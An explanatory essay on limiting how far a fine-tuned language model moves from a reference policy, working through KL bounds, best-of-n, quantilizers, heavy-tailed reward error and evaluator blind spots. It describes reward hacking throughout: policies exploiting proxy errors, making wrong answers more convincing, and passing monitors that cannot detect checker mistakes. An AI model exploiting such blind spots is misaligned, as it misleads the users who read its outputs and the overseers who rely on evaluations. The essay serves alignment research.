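# Certifying a reference policy when the only evaluator is the one already in doubt

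## Limiting how far a model may move from a reference policy

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text and then, in later stages, to produce outputs that score highly on some measure of quality. The score always has errors, and hard optimization tends to produce outputs that exploit them. Developers therefore often limit how far the optimized model may move from an earlier one, the *reference policy*. The idea is that a model that stays near a tolerable starting point cannot go too badly wrong. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two probability distributions.

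A company might want a model to write one-paragraph summaries of research papers. Given a paper, the model assigns a probability to every possible summary and then draws one. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given an input is called a *policy*. The company starts with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, and trains it further to imitate a few thousand summaries by working scientists. The result is a *supervised fine-tuned model*. Either model can serve as the reference policy.

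The company wants readers to come away with a correct idea of what the paper found. A summary's *true value* is how well it does this, whether or not anyone can tell. Nobody can supply the true value of the huge number of summaries that training goes through, so the company hires *evaluators* to compare pairs of summaries and pick the better one (a model or procedure that does the same job is also an evaluator). A second model learns to predict their picks and gives every summary a number. This number is the *proxy reward*, and it is what training actually increases.

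OpenAI built nearly this system in 2020, using Reddit posts instead of papers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with a model that imitated the posters' own summaries, collected about 64,000 comparisons from paid labelers, and trained a reward model on them. Only the difference between two of the reward model's scores is meaningful. A difference of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary. The researchers set the standard, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot see it, and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons on their own. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labels therefore approximated the researchers' judgement fairly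 well, and the reward model's score approximated the labels.

### Measuring the distance

Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the reference. For a given input, the KL divergence of π from π₀ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The fraction, called the *density ratio*, is how many times as likely the output y is under the optimized policy as under the reference. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the optimized policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite if the optimized policy can produce an output that the reference cannot.

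Now sort the company's summaries into two kinds, sound and misleading, and suppose that the reference misleads in 1 case out of 100. Training raises this to 10 out of 100. The density ratio is 10 for misleading summaries and 0.90/0.99 for sound ones, which gives

$$0.10\,\ln 10 + 0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.230 - 0.086 = 0.144 \text{ nats}$$

So a tenfold rise in the bad outcome takes about a seventh of a nat. A policy that misled every single time would sit ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference. (Both figures are minimums. Real summaries differ in many other ways, and any further differences between the two policies add to the total.)

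A ceiling on the divergence is called a *KL budget*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, used targets of 6 nats on one writing task and 10 on another, for outputs only 24 tokens (word pieces) long. Both targets exceed 4.6 nats.

### Three ways of staying close

In reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier, the standard method is to charge for distance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form:

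$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r(x,y) is the proxy reward for output y on input x, and β is the penalty per nat. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the reference, which may be the supervised fine-tuned model or the base model, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. At each token, it compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign and subtracts β times the difference from the reward. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03 and scaled the score to a standard deviation of one. If the trained model was a hundred times more likely than the reference to produce a summary, that summary lost about 0.14 points, which is a small penalty if its score rises by a full point.

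The optimal policy for this problem multiplies the reference's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the proxy reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An output with zero probability under the reference therefore can't appear. For a suitable β, the penalized problem is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward within a fixed KL distance, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes in its discussion of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used this equivalence directly in some runs, adjusting β during training until the divergence reached its target.

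The penalty is still widely used. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combines reward with a KL penalty toward the base model. Other developers drop the penalty, particularly where a program can check the answer. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero for most of its work on such tasks. Without some limit on how far the optimized model can move, we can infer very little about it from what we know of the reference.

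*Best-of-n* sampling needs no training of the policy at all. The company draws n summaries of a paper from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. To come out on top a summary must first turn up among the n draws, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. The divergence also has a formula, which is exact when ties are negligible:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

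Best-of-n sampling gives a divergence from the reference policy of 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats. The paper also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so divergences are not comparable between the two methods.

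The *quantilizer* comes from a more theoretical literature. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper as a substitute for agents that maximize an imperfect goal without restraint. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference's outputs, ranked by proxy reward. With q = 0.1, the company could approximate one by drawing 1,000 summaries, keeping the 100 with the highest scores, and picking one of those at random. Each summary in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference, summaries below the cut can no longer be chosen, and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference. As q shrinks toward zero it approaches a pure maximizer, but it can still choose only outputs the reference might produce.

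A quantilizer picks blindly among the options above the cut, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest scorer, where an error in the score is most likely to matter. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015). In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), each with a score that a maximizer could exploit. The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping robot and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

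### Why closeness should help, and what it leaves open

One reason to keep a model close to the reference policy is that a reward model's scores are most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on, and most of those come from the reference or something like it. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as a purpose of their penalty, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same account. To test what happens when a policy strays, Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each more strongly than the last, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference.

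Gao and colleagues then studied the effect in an artificial setting, where one large reward model stood in for the humans and smaller ones learned from its labels. The "true" score again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At any given distance, runs with the penalty got no better true scores than runs without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. These results are some evidence that short distances are safer, but staying close does not guarantee safety. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy's errors are extreme enough, a policy can get an enormous proxy score with almost no divergence from the base model and still be no better than it.

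The other reason is that whatever is rare under the reference stays fairly rare, even if the proxy is worthless. If the company's reference writes a certain disastrous summary once in a million draws, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten thousand, however highly the proxy scores it. This bound requires no theory of how the score fails, but it helps only if the disaster is rare under the reference. If 1 summary in 100 is misleading, the ceiling for best-of-100 is 100%, which offers no protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the KL penalty, which limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The policy's chance of exploiting its checker is guaranteed to be small only if both the divergence and the reference's own chance of doing so are small.

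A reference policy can itself be poor. In the 2019 experiments, the reference for summarization was a base model. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of its summaries from each of two datasets and found only 6 in each that made no unsupported statements. A very tight limit would have kept the optimized policy close to a model that made unsupported statements in four out of five summaries. Labelers also preferred the optimized model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though that model mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick, and they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it. They could notice these problems because a summary is easy to compare with a short Reddit post. Checking a research paper takes longer, and some readers would still get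 it wrong.

The benefit of staying close to the reference depends on how good the reference is, so someone has to supply a *certificate*, which is a stated bound on its true value or its rate of bad outputs, together with the assumptions the bound rests on. The available judge is the evaluator whose labels produced the faulty proxy. Suppose the company's labelers never read the methods section, and so approve any fluent summary that reports a correlation as a cause. Such summaries are a *blind spot*, a class of bad outputs that an evaluator cannot tell from good ones. The proxy reward learns to tolerate them, which is why the company wanted a limit. But if it asks the same labelers how often the reference writes such summaries, they will answer "almost never", whatever the real rate is. The company could estimate the real rate with an *answer key*, meaning labels it knows to be right by some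 other means. With enough of those it could have trained a better proxy to begin with, though a certificate may need far fewer of them than training does.

Taylor's argument assumes that the reference policy's own expected cost is acceptable, and works out how much worse a quantilizer could make things. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of reference. According to the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the reference must be a distribution that someone could sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. The post suggests using a model trained on what humans do instead. One commenter replied that the purely statistical cost of filtering mattered less than the chance that the training distribution was unsafe from the start. For the company with the summarizer, the assumption is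 the figure of 1 in 100, which the example stipulated. With a real model, someone would have to determine that figure, and it is not obvious how.

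## What must be known about the reference before the limit guarantees anything

The company with the summarizer could replace the assumed error rate with a measured one. Suppose it draws 1,000 summaries from the reference, each of a different paper, and its labelers flag 20 as misleading. It plans to use best-of-16, which means sampling sixteen summaries of each paper from the reference and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence from the reference is then at most ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, by the best-of-n formula.

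Four inequalities show how the protection that limit gives readers depends on the reference. In them, p₀ is the share of the reference's outputs that are truly bad, flagged or not, and p is the share after optimization. A box marks each term that depends on the true value of the reference's outputs. The company can calculate everything else from the two models' probabilities or its choice of n, without judging any summaries.

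### From the reference's error rate to the optimized policy's

Sorting outputs into two bins, good and bad, throws away information, and that can never increase the divergence between two distributions. (Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.) So the two-bin divergence is at most the full one:

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{\boxed{p_0}}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\boxed{p_0}}\;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

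A computer can solve this for the largest possible p. For a formula, split the logarithms. The terms p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) never add up to less than −ln 2, and the term containing ln 1/(1−p₀) is never negative, so the left side is at least p ln(1/p₀) − ln 2. Hence

$$p\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\ln 2}{\ln\left(1/\boxed{p_0}\right)}\tag{a}$$

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use this step in a short proof of a classical result about how often a guess among many hypotheses must be wrong. If 2% of the reference's summaries are truly bad, the formula caps the optimized policy's share of bad summaries at 65%, and solving the two-bin inequality exactly gives 64%. A policy that makes every bad summary about 32 times as likely and scales down the probabilities of all the good ones reaches 64%, so the KL budget alone cannot give a tighter bound.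 *Verifier Errors in RLVR* relies on Pinsker's inequality, a looser related bound under which p and p₀ differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, or 96 percentage points at 1.84 nats.

A cap on the density ratio is a stronger condition. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, then neither does any class of outputs:

$$p\;\le\; n\,\boxed{p_0}\tag{b}$$

For best-of-16 this gives 32%, and the exact worst case is a little lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the full distribution. If no two outputs tie, the chance that best-of-n returns y is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The worst case occurs when every bad summary outscores every good one. Best-of-16 then returns a good summary only if all sixteen draws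 are good, so it returns a bad one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. If the proxy instead ranks every bad summary below every good one, best-of-16 returns a bad one only when all sixteen are bad, which happens less than once in 10²⁷ papers. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the rate stays at 2%.

(The same paper shows that the formula for the divergence of best-of-n, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. With only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 however large n becomes. A certificate needs only the upper bound, so the correction does no harm here.)

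The gap between the two kinds of limit widens as the reference gets cleaner:

| Truly bad under the reference | Worst case for best-of-16 | Worst case for any policy within 1.84 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 26% |

A reference with 200 times fewer bad outputs lowers the right-hand figure only from 64% to 26%, because bound (a) depends on the logarithm of p₀. To certify from the KL budget alone that at most 1% of summaries mislead, the company would need a reference that misleads about once in 10⁸² draws, and no test could establish a rate that low. With best-of-16, a rate of once in 1,600 is enough. The right-hand column normally applies to a company that trains by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the penalty limits the average log ratio but not individual ratios.

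All these figures are averages over the papers the company feeds in, and they hold only if the mix of papers stays the same. The company would also have to know how the faults are spread across papers. If the reference's 2% consists of a few impossible papers that it gets wrong on every draw, best-of-16 cannot push the rate above 2%.

### From the reference's costs to the optimized policy's

Bad summaries are not equally bad. Let C be an output's true cost, meaning how far it falls short of a perfect output. For any positive number λ,

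$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\boxed{\ln \mathbb{E}_{0}\left[e^{\lambda C}\right]}}{\lambda}\tag{c}$$

where the subscript 0 means an average over the reference's outputs. To prove it, multiply the reference's probability for each output by $e^{\lambda C}$ and rescale, which gives a new policy tilted toward costly outputs. The divergence of π from this tilted policy works out to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]+\ln\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda C}]$. No divergence is negative, and rearranging gives (c). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches the same inequality for rewards from a general identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

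The tilted policy is the worst case. It has the same form as the target policy of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but with true cost in place of the proxy reward, so (c) describes what happens if the proxy turns out to reward harm. Bound (a) is the special case in which bad outputs have cost 1, good outputs have cost 0, and λ is ln(1/p₀). The boxed average is then just under 2.

The exponential makes the boxed term hard to estimate, because a few very costly outputs can outweigh everything else in it. Things are simpler if true value V is *sub-Gaussian* under the reference with parameter σ. This means that $\ln\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda(V-\mathbb{E}_0 V)}]\le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every λ, so extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or rarer. The right side of (c), applied to deviations from the mean, becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$.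 It is smallest when λ is $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$, and the result is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]-\boxed{\mathbb{E}_{0}[V]}\,\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\boxed{\sigma^2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\tag{d}$$

Mroueh was mainly interested in the upper bound. Experimenters had noticed that reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, and (d) shows that no algorithm can beat that rate if the tails are sub-Gaussian. A certificate needs the lower bound, which allows mean true value to fall by as much as 1.92σ at 1.84 nats. The company also has to know the level it starts from.

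In one case, σ can be set without studying the reference. If true value must lie between 0 and 1, σ = ½ works for every reference. But the permitted fall is then 0.96, nearly the whole scale, and (d) reduces to Pinsker's inequality.

### Why the reference's average is not enough

Suppose a reference misstates a drug dose tenfold in one of every 10,000 summaries, each of these errors loses 10,000 points of true value, and everything else it writes is perfect. Its mean is 1 point below perfect. A clumsier reference with the same mean never gets a dose wrong but loses exactly 1 point on every summary through bad wording. Any policy that writes only summaries the clumsier reference could write also loses 1 point per summary, however hard the company optimizes. Best-of-16 from the reference with the dosing error can lose an average of 16 points per summary, and some policy within 1.84 nats of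 that reference loses about 2,600.

Knowing the standard deviation as well as the average is still not enough. For the dosing error, the standard deviation is 100 points, and using that as σ in bound (d) would put the largest possible fall at about 190. But the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian definition is about 2,300.

If the density ratio is capped, knowing the reference's mean cost would be enough. A cost that is never negative can rise at most n-fold on average, which is where the figure of 16 comes from. (This works only for costs. If a reference owes its good average to rare and enormously useful summaries, optimization can drop them altogether, and no cap on the ratio prevents that.) But the company has to estimate the mean cost from 1,000 samples, and the estimate cannot equal the true figure of 1 point. There is a 90% chance that no sample contains the dosing error, which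 would make the estimate zero, and a single sample with the error would raise it to 10 points.

### Scarce samples and invisible faults

If the labelers recognize a wrong dose whenever they see one, the company's only problem is too few labeled samples, which it can solve by paying for more. After 1,000 draws with no dosing error, it can be 95% confident that the reference's error rate is below about 0.3%. That limits the rate under best-of-16 to 4.7%, whereas a KL budget of 1.84 nats alone would still permit 43%. About 30,000 draws with no error would lower the limit on the reference's rate to 1 in 10,000. A true rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1% could plausibly have produced the 20 flags, and at the upper end best-of-16 could mislead nearly 40% of the time. Labelers also tend to notice a visible fault once optimization makes it common. At a rate of 26%, they would see it within the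 first few optimized summaries.

None of this works for a fault the labelers approve. Suppose all 20 flags are correct, but another 2% of the reference's summaries report a correlation as a cause and go unnoticed. Then p₀ is 4%, and the worst case for best-of-16 is 48%. With a million draws, the company could estimate the 2% flag rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but it would still miss half the faults. Inspecting the optimized policy's outputs wouldn't help either, because the same people would approve them.

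Faults invisible to the labelers are also more likely to approach the worst case. The proxy learned from the labelers' picks, so it has probably learned to rank the faults they flag near the bottom, and best-of-16 will then almost never return one. Those picks did not teach it to rank the faults they approve low. If a confident causal claim reads better than a hedged correlation, the proxy may well rank the causal claim near the top.

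*Verifier Errors in RLVR* formalizes this difference for a model trained against an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The analysis assumes that a monitor can see every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. The checker returns the same verdicts in a world where all accepted answers are right as in one where some are wrong, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. Any monitor that works from this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both worlds.

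Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify them, because the record would stay the same if the right and wrong labels on accepted answers were swapped. No monitor can therefore guarantee the correct label for any particular accepted answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses the same swap to show that no correction based only on the policy, the reference and the checker, including a KL penalty, can be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones. The theorem excludes only a guarantee that covers every possible labeling, so a method can still succeed on a particular task. Outside information, such as an answer key for some of the answers or a justified assumption about which errors are possible, can also rule out the swap.

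### Trying to infer the tails of true value from the proxy

Bounds (c) and (d) require the company to know how often the reference produces extremely costly outputs, and how costly they are. The company can measure the tails of the proxy reward by scoring as many reference outputs as it likes. Mroueh points out that developers can't do the same for the "golden" reward, the paper's name for true value, and offers two results that carry bounds over from the proxy to the golden reward.

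The result for best-of-n assumes that the proxy is within ε of true value on every possible output. Mean true value then improves by at most the square-root term in (d), calculated with the proxy's σ, plus an error allowance of 1.56ε when n = 16. The result for reinforcement learning assumes that the proxy overestimates true value by an amount that grows with distance from the reference. Mroueh subtracts a matching penalty from the square-root term, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores rise and then fall.

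Both results limit how much the policy can improve, but a certificate needs a limit on how much it can get worse. The best-of-n assumption provides one. Selection never lowers the mean proxy reward, so mean true value can fall by at most 1.56ε. However, ε has to hold for every output, including those nobody can judge. If the proxy misses the dosing error completely, ε is at least 5,000 even after the best possible shift of the proxy's scale. The permitted loss is then about 7,800 points, while bound (b) gave 16. Assuming that ε is small therefore means assuming that the proxy misses no serious error.

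Kwa and colleagues asked whether KL limits work at all when errors can be extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. For a heavy-tailed cost, the average of $e^{\lambda C}$ is infinite for every positive λ, so bound (c) gives no finite limit. Their first theorem shows that no other bound based on KL divergence could do better, because a distribution with an arbitrarily large mean can lie within an arbitrarily small divergence of any heavy-tailed one. To prove this, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of values above it to c/t, for a constant c. The mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over the original tail probability, which goes to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

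For example, suppose the probability that a summary loses more than x points is 1/x² for x of 1 or more, so the mean loss is 2 points. Losses of over a million points then occur about once in 10¹² draws. Raising their probability to one in 10,000 takes about 0.0017 nats and brings the mean loss to about 200 points. Raising the probability of losing over a billion points to one in a million takes less than 0.00003 nats and brings the mean loss to about 2,000 points.

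Kwa and colleagues applied the theorem to the proxy reward, which they write as true value plus an error. The policies described earlier, with enormous proxy rewards and no gain in true value, exist whenever the error is heavy-tailed and true value is not. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might not find them. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no ceiling.

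That guarantee depends heavily on the proxy's error being independent of true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true value is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact except on middling outputs, where its errors are normally distributed with mean zero. As the threshold on proxy reward rises, nearly every output that clears it is a middling one with a large positive error, so mean true value gets no higher than the top of the middling range, even though true value itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores decline with reward models whose tails were probably light.

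Other formal work also finds that tails matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when all the tails are light. It is hard to rely on that result for a certificate, because the counterexample also has light tails, and dependence there caps a gain that would otherwise have no limit.

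The shape of the error's tail therefore matters, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure it on two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling scored highest. The best one they found beat the average by about 1.9 points, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13 nats, for a gain of about 0.02 points. They acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the space. A model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs and so cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, so the question is whether a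 heavy-tailed curve fits over the range that matters.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack one such model directly with strings of tokens, under a KL penalty, its rewards had a markedly heavier upper tail. These rewards came from the trained policy rather than the reference, so they don't directly test the theorem's condition, but they do suggest that ordinary sampling can miss outputs that a reward model scores wrongly.

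Their remedy is to limit Rényi divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily than KL divergence because it averages a power of the ratio rather than its logarithm. Best-of-16 has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of at most 2.11. Under any policy within that limit, a fault with probability 0.01% under the reference would have probability at most 2.9%, which is between the 0.16% and 26% in the table. In their experiments, scores from a separate reward model held up better under this limit than under a KL limit. The guarantee still includes a constant for how heavy the tail is under the reference, and that constant has to describe the tail of true value if the guarantee is to cover true value.

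The tail tests measured the observed reward, but the theorem concerns the unobserved error. Kwa and colleagues call a light-tailed reward a strong indication of light-tailed error. They concede in a footnote that error and true value could both be heavy-tailed while their sum, the reward, is not, but they consider this unusual. It requires outputs whose terrible true value is canceled by an equally large error in their favor, so that their scores look ordinary. The dosing error is such an output if the labelers can't see it, because its true value is 10,000 points down and the error in its reward is 10,000 points up. Blind spots inherently produce this cancellation, so a light-tailed reward is weak evidence against them.

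An ordinary score at least gives the policy no huge incentive to seek out such outputs, but a small advantage in score can be enough. At the penalty of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of one summary over another by 28 if the first scores 0.1 points higher.

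## Grading the reference's outputs, and where the reasoning becomes circular

The obvious way to fill in the boxed terms is to sample the reference and grade the sample. The company has already done this. Its labelers flagged 20 of 1,000 outputs, which gives 2% for p₀ and a worst case of 28% for best-of-16. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2% measures only how often the labelers flagged an output.

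### Learning error and label error

Let L be the grade the labelers would give an output if the company asked them, on the same scale as the proxy reward r and true value V. The proxy's error then has two parts:

$$r-V=(r-L)+(L-V)$$

The difference r − L is *learning error*, which arises because the reward model is trained on only some of the labelers' judgements and has to predict the rest. The difference L − V is *label error*, which would remain even if every prediction matched the labelers' judgements.

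Fresh labels expose learning error without circular reasoning, because the labelers are the best authority on what they would say. The company can have them grade the summaries that its reward model scores highest, then count the disagreements. More labels also reduce the error. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and all of them improved with more data beyond that point.

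This treatment does not remove label error, because the same labelers, or new ones with the same habits, will repeat it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the general lemma that anything an evaluator computes from its perception of an input is the same for all inputs it cannot tell apart.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that 2% of the reference's summaries make a causal claim that the labelers approve. In world A, the studies behind those summaries were randomized experiments, so the causal wording is right. In world B, the researchers only observed people, so the wording misleads. The difference appears only in the studies' methods sections. Suppose also that the reference writes the same summaries with the same probabilities in both worlds. In both, another 2% of the summaries are bad and the labelers flag them, and the rest are good.

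The company's record consists of m summaries and their grades. The probability of any particular record is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi_0(y_i)\,\Pr(L_i\mid y_i)$$

This product doesn't depend on true value, so every record is equally likely in world A and world B. By Bayes' rule, even a million labels would leave the odds between the two worlds unchanged. But the certificates should differ, because the true rate p₀ is 2% in world A and 4% in world B.

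If a procedure that turns such a record into an upper limit on p₀ must give a correct limit at least 95% of the time in every world, then in world B it must return 4% or more at least 95% of the time. Records have the same distribution in world A, so the procedure will return 4% or more just as often there, even though the true rate is 2%. If the blind spot can be any size, there is also a world in which every approved summary is bad. The only correct limit there is 100%, so a procedure that meets the requirement in every world must return 100% nearly always.

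*Verifier Errors in RLVR* used an argument of this form about monitoring a training run. No training happens here. The trouble is already present when the company grades the untouched reference. Statisticians would say that p₀ is not *identifiable* from the labels. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, builds this condition into a definition, under which an evaluation can verify a hypothesis only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of observations. (The hypotheses there concern a model's hidden alignment, but the condition is the same.)

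The proof covers only procedures that use nothing but the labelers' grades. Anyone who reads the methods sections can tell the two worlds apart in an afternoon, because those sections contain information that the grades do not. A useful certificate needs either information beyond the grades or an assumption about how large the blind spot can be.

### Why PAC-Bayes bounds can ignore the starting point

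Statistical learning theory seems to offer a counterexample. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, also compare a learned distribution Q with a fixed starting distribution P, and they also charge for the KL divergence between them. Yet they contain no term for how good P is. In one common form, for m independent labeled examples and losses between 0 and 1, the inequality

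$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\left(2\sqrt{m}/\delta\right)}{2m}}$$

holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R(Q) is the expected loss on new examples and $\hat R(Q)$ is the average loss on the sample. The only demand on P, usually called the prior, is that someone fixes it before seeing the sample.

Suppose the company runs 20 versions of its summarizer on the same 1,000 papers, and the labelers flag 1% of the best version's summaries. P gives every version equal weight and Q puts all its weight on the best one, so the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. With δ at 5%, the upper bound on the best version's rate on new papers is 8.1%. The bound would still be 8.1% if the other 19 versions had failed on every paper, which would put the average under P at about 95%. Bound (b) would not rule out that a policy optimized from a reference that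 bad fails every time.

In bounds (a) to (d), the KL term extends what the company knows about the reference to a policy that nobody has graded. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the company has graded Q directly, and the KL term corrects for having chosen Q after looking at the grades. That works because the theorem assumes the labels in the sample are true. If the loss is "a labeler flagged it", then R(Q) is the rate at which labelers would flag new summaries, and the 8.1% bound applies only to that rate and is the same in worlds A and B.

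If the company had trustworthy labels, it could grade the optimized policy's outputs directly and would not need to certify a reference. A KL limit is useful only if the labels are more trustworthy on the reference's outputs than on the optimized policy's.

### Evaluators that fail only on selected outputs

An evaluator that is unreliable on optimized outputs may often still be reliable on the reference's outputs. Suppose the labelers wrongly approve 1 in 1,000 of the reference's summaries and make no other mistakes. The company then uses best-of-1,000, which draws 1,000 summaries of each paper from the reference and returns the one a proxy ranks highest. If the proxy ranks the wrongly approved summaries first, the company returns one of them for 63% of papers. The labelers judge as they did before, but they are now wrong about most of the summaries they read. On this view, someone can distrust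 the labelers' verdicts on optimized summaries and still use their verdicts to certify the reference without circular reasoning, because the labelers' mistakes were rare until optimization made them common.

Experiments give the reply some support. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a policy trained against a judge without access to correct answers can learn to make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured how well judge models did on a fixed set of human-written stories, then used the same judges to train story-writing policies. They rated the results with a larger judge, which they treated as the ground truth. After training, one judge that reasons before answering agreed with the larger judge on 83.2% of the fixed comparisons, up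 from 60.0%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, the policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542. If accuracy on ordinary stories predicts so little about what happens under optimization, a failure under optimization is weak evidence that the judge was inaccurate beforehand.

Optimization can make a sound evaluator look broken. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks where success requires two things at once, such as a correct answer to a school math problem and the required format. It scores a format checker by its AUC, the chance that the checker ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half. If a share q of the failures have the right format, even a perfect format checker scores those the same as successes, so its AUC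 is 1 − q/2. As the policy learned the format during training, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The paper recommends testing a checker directly on the failures it is supposed to catch, preferably on a reference distribution that still contains them. This is a good reason to grade the reference rather than the optimized policy, but the test also requires trusted labels for the condition being checked.

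That requirement creates a difficulty for the reply. The reply replaces a general suspicion of the labelers with one number, the share of the reference's outputs that are bad but approved, and the bounds multiply that number. Certifying a 1% limit for best-of-16 needs a reference rate of 1 in 1,600, so even if the company could remove every summary the labelers flag, the labelers must wrongly approve no more than about 1 in 1,600 of the rest.

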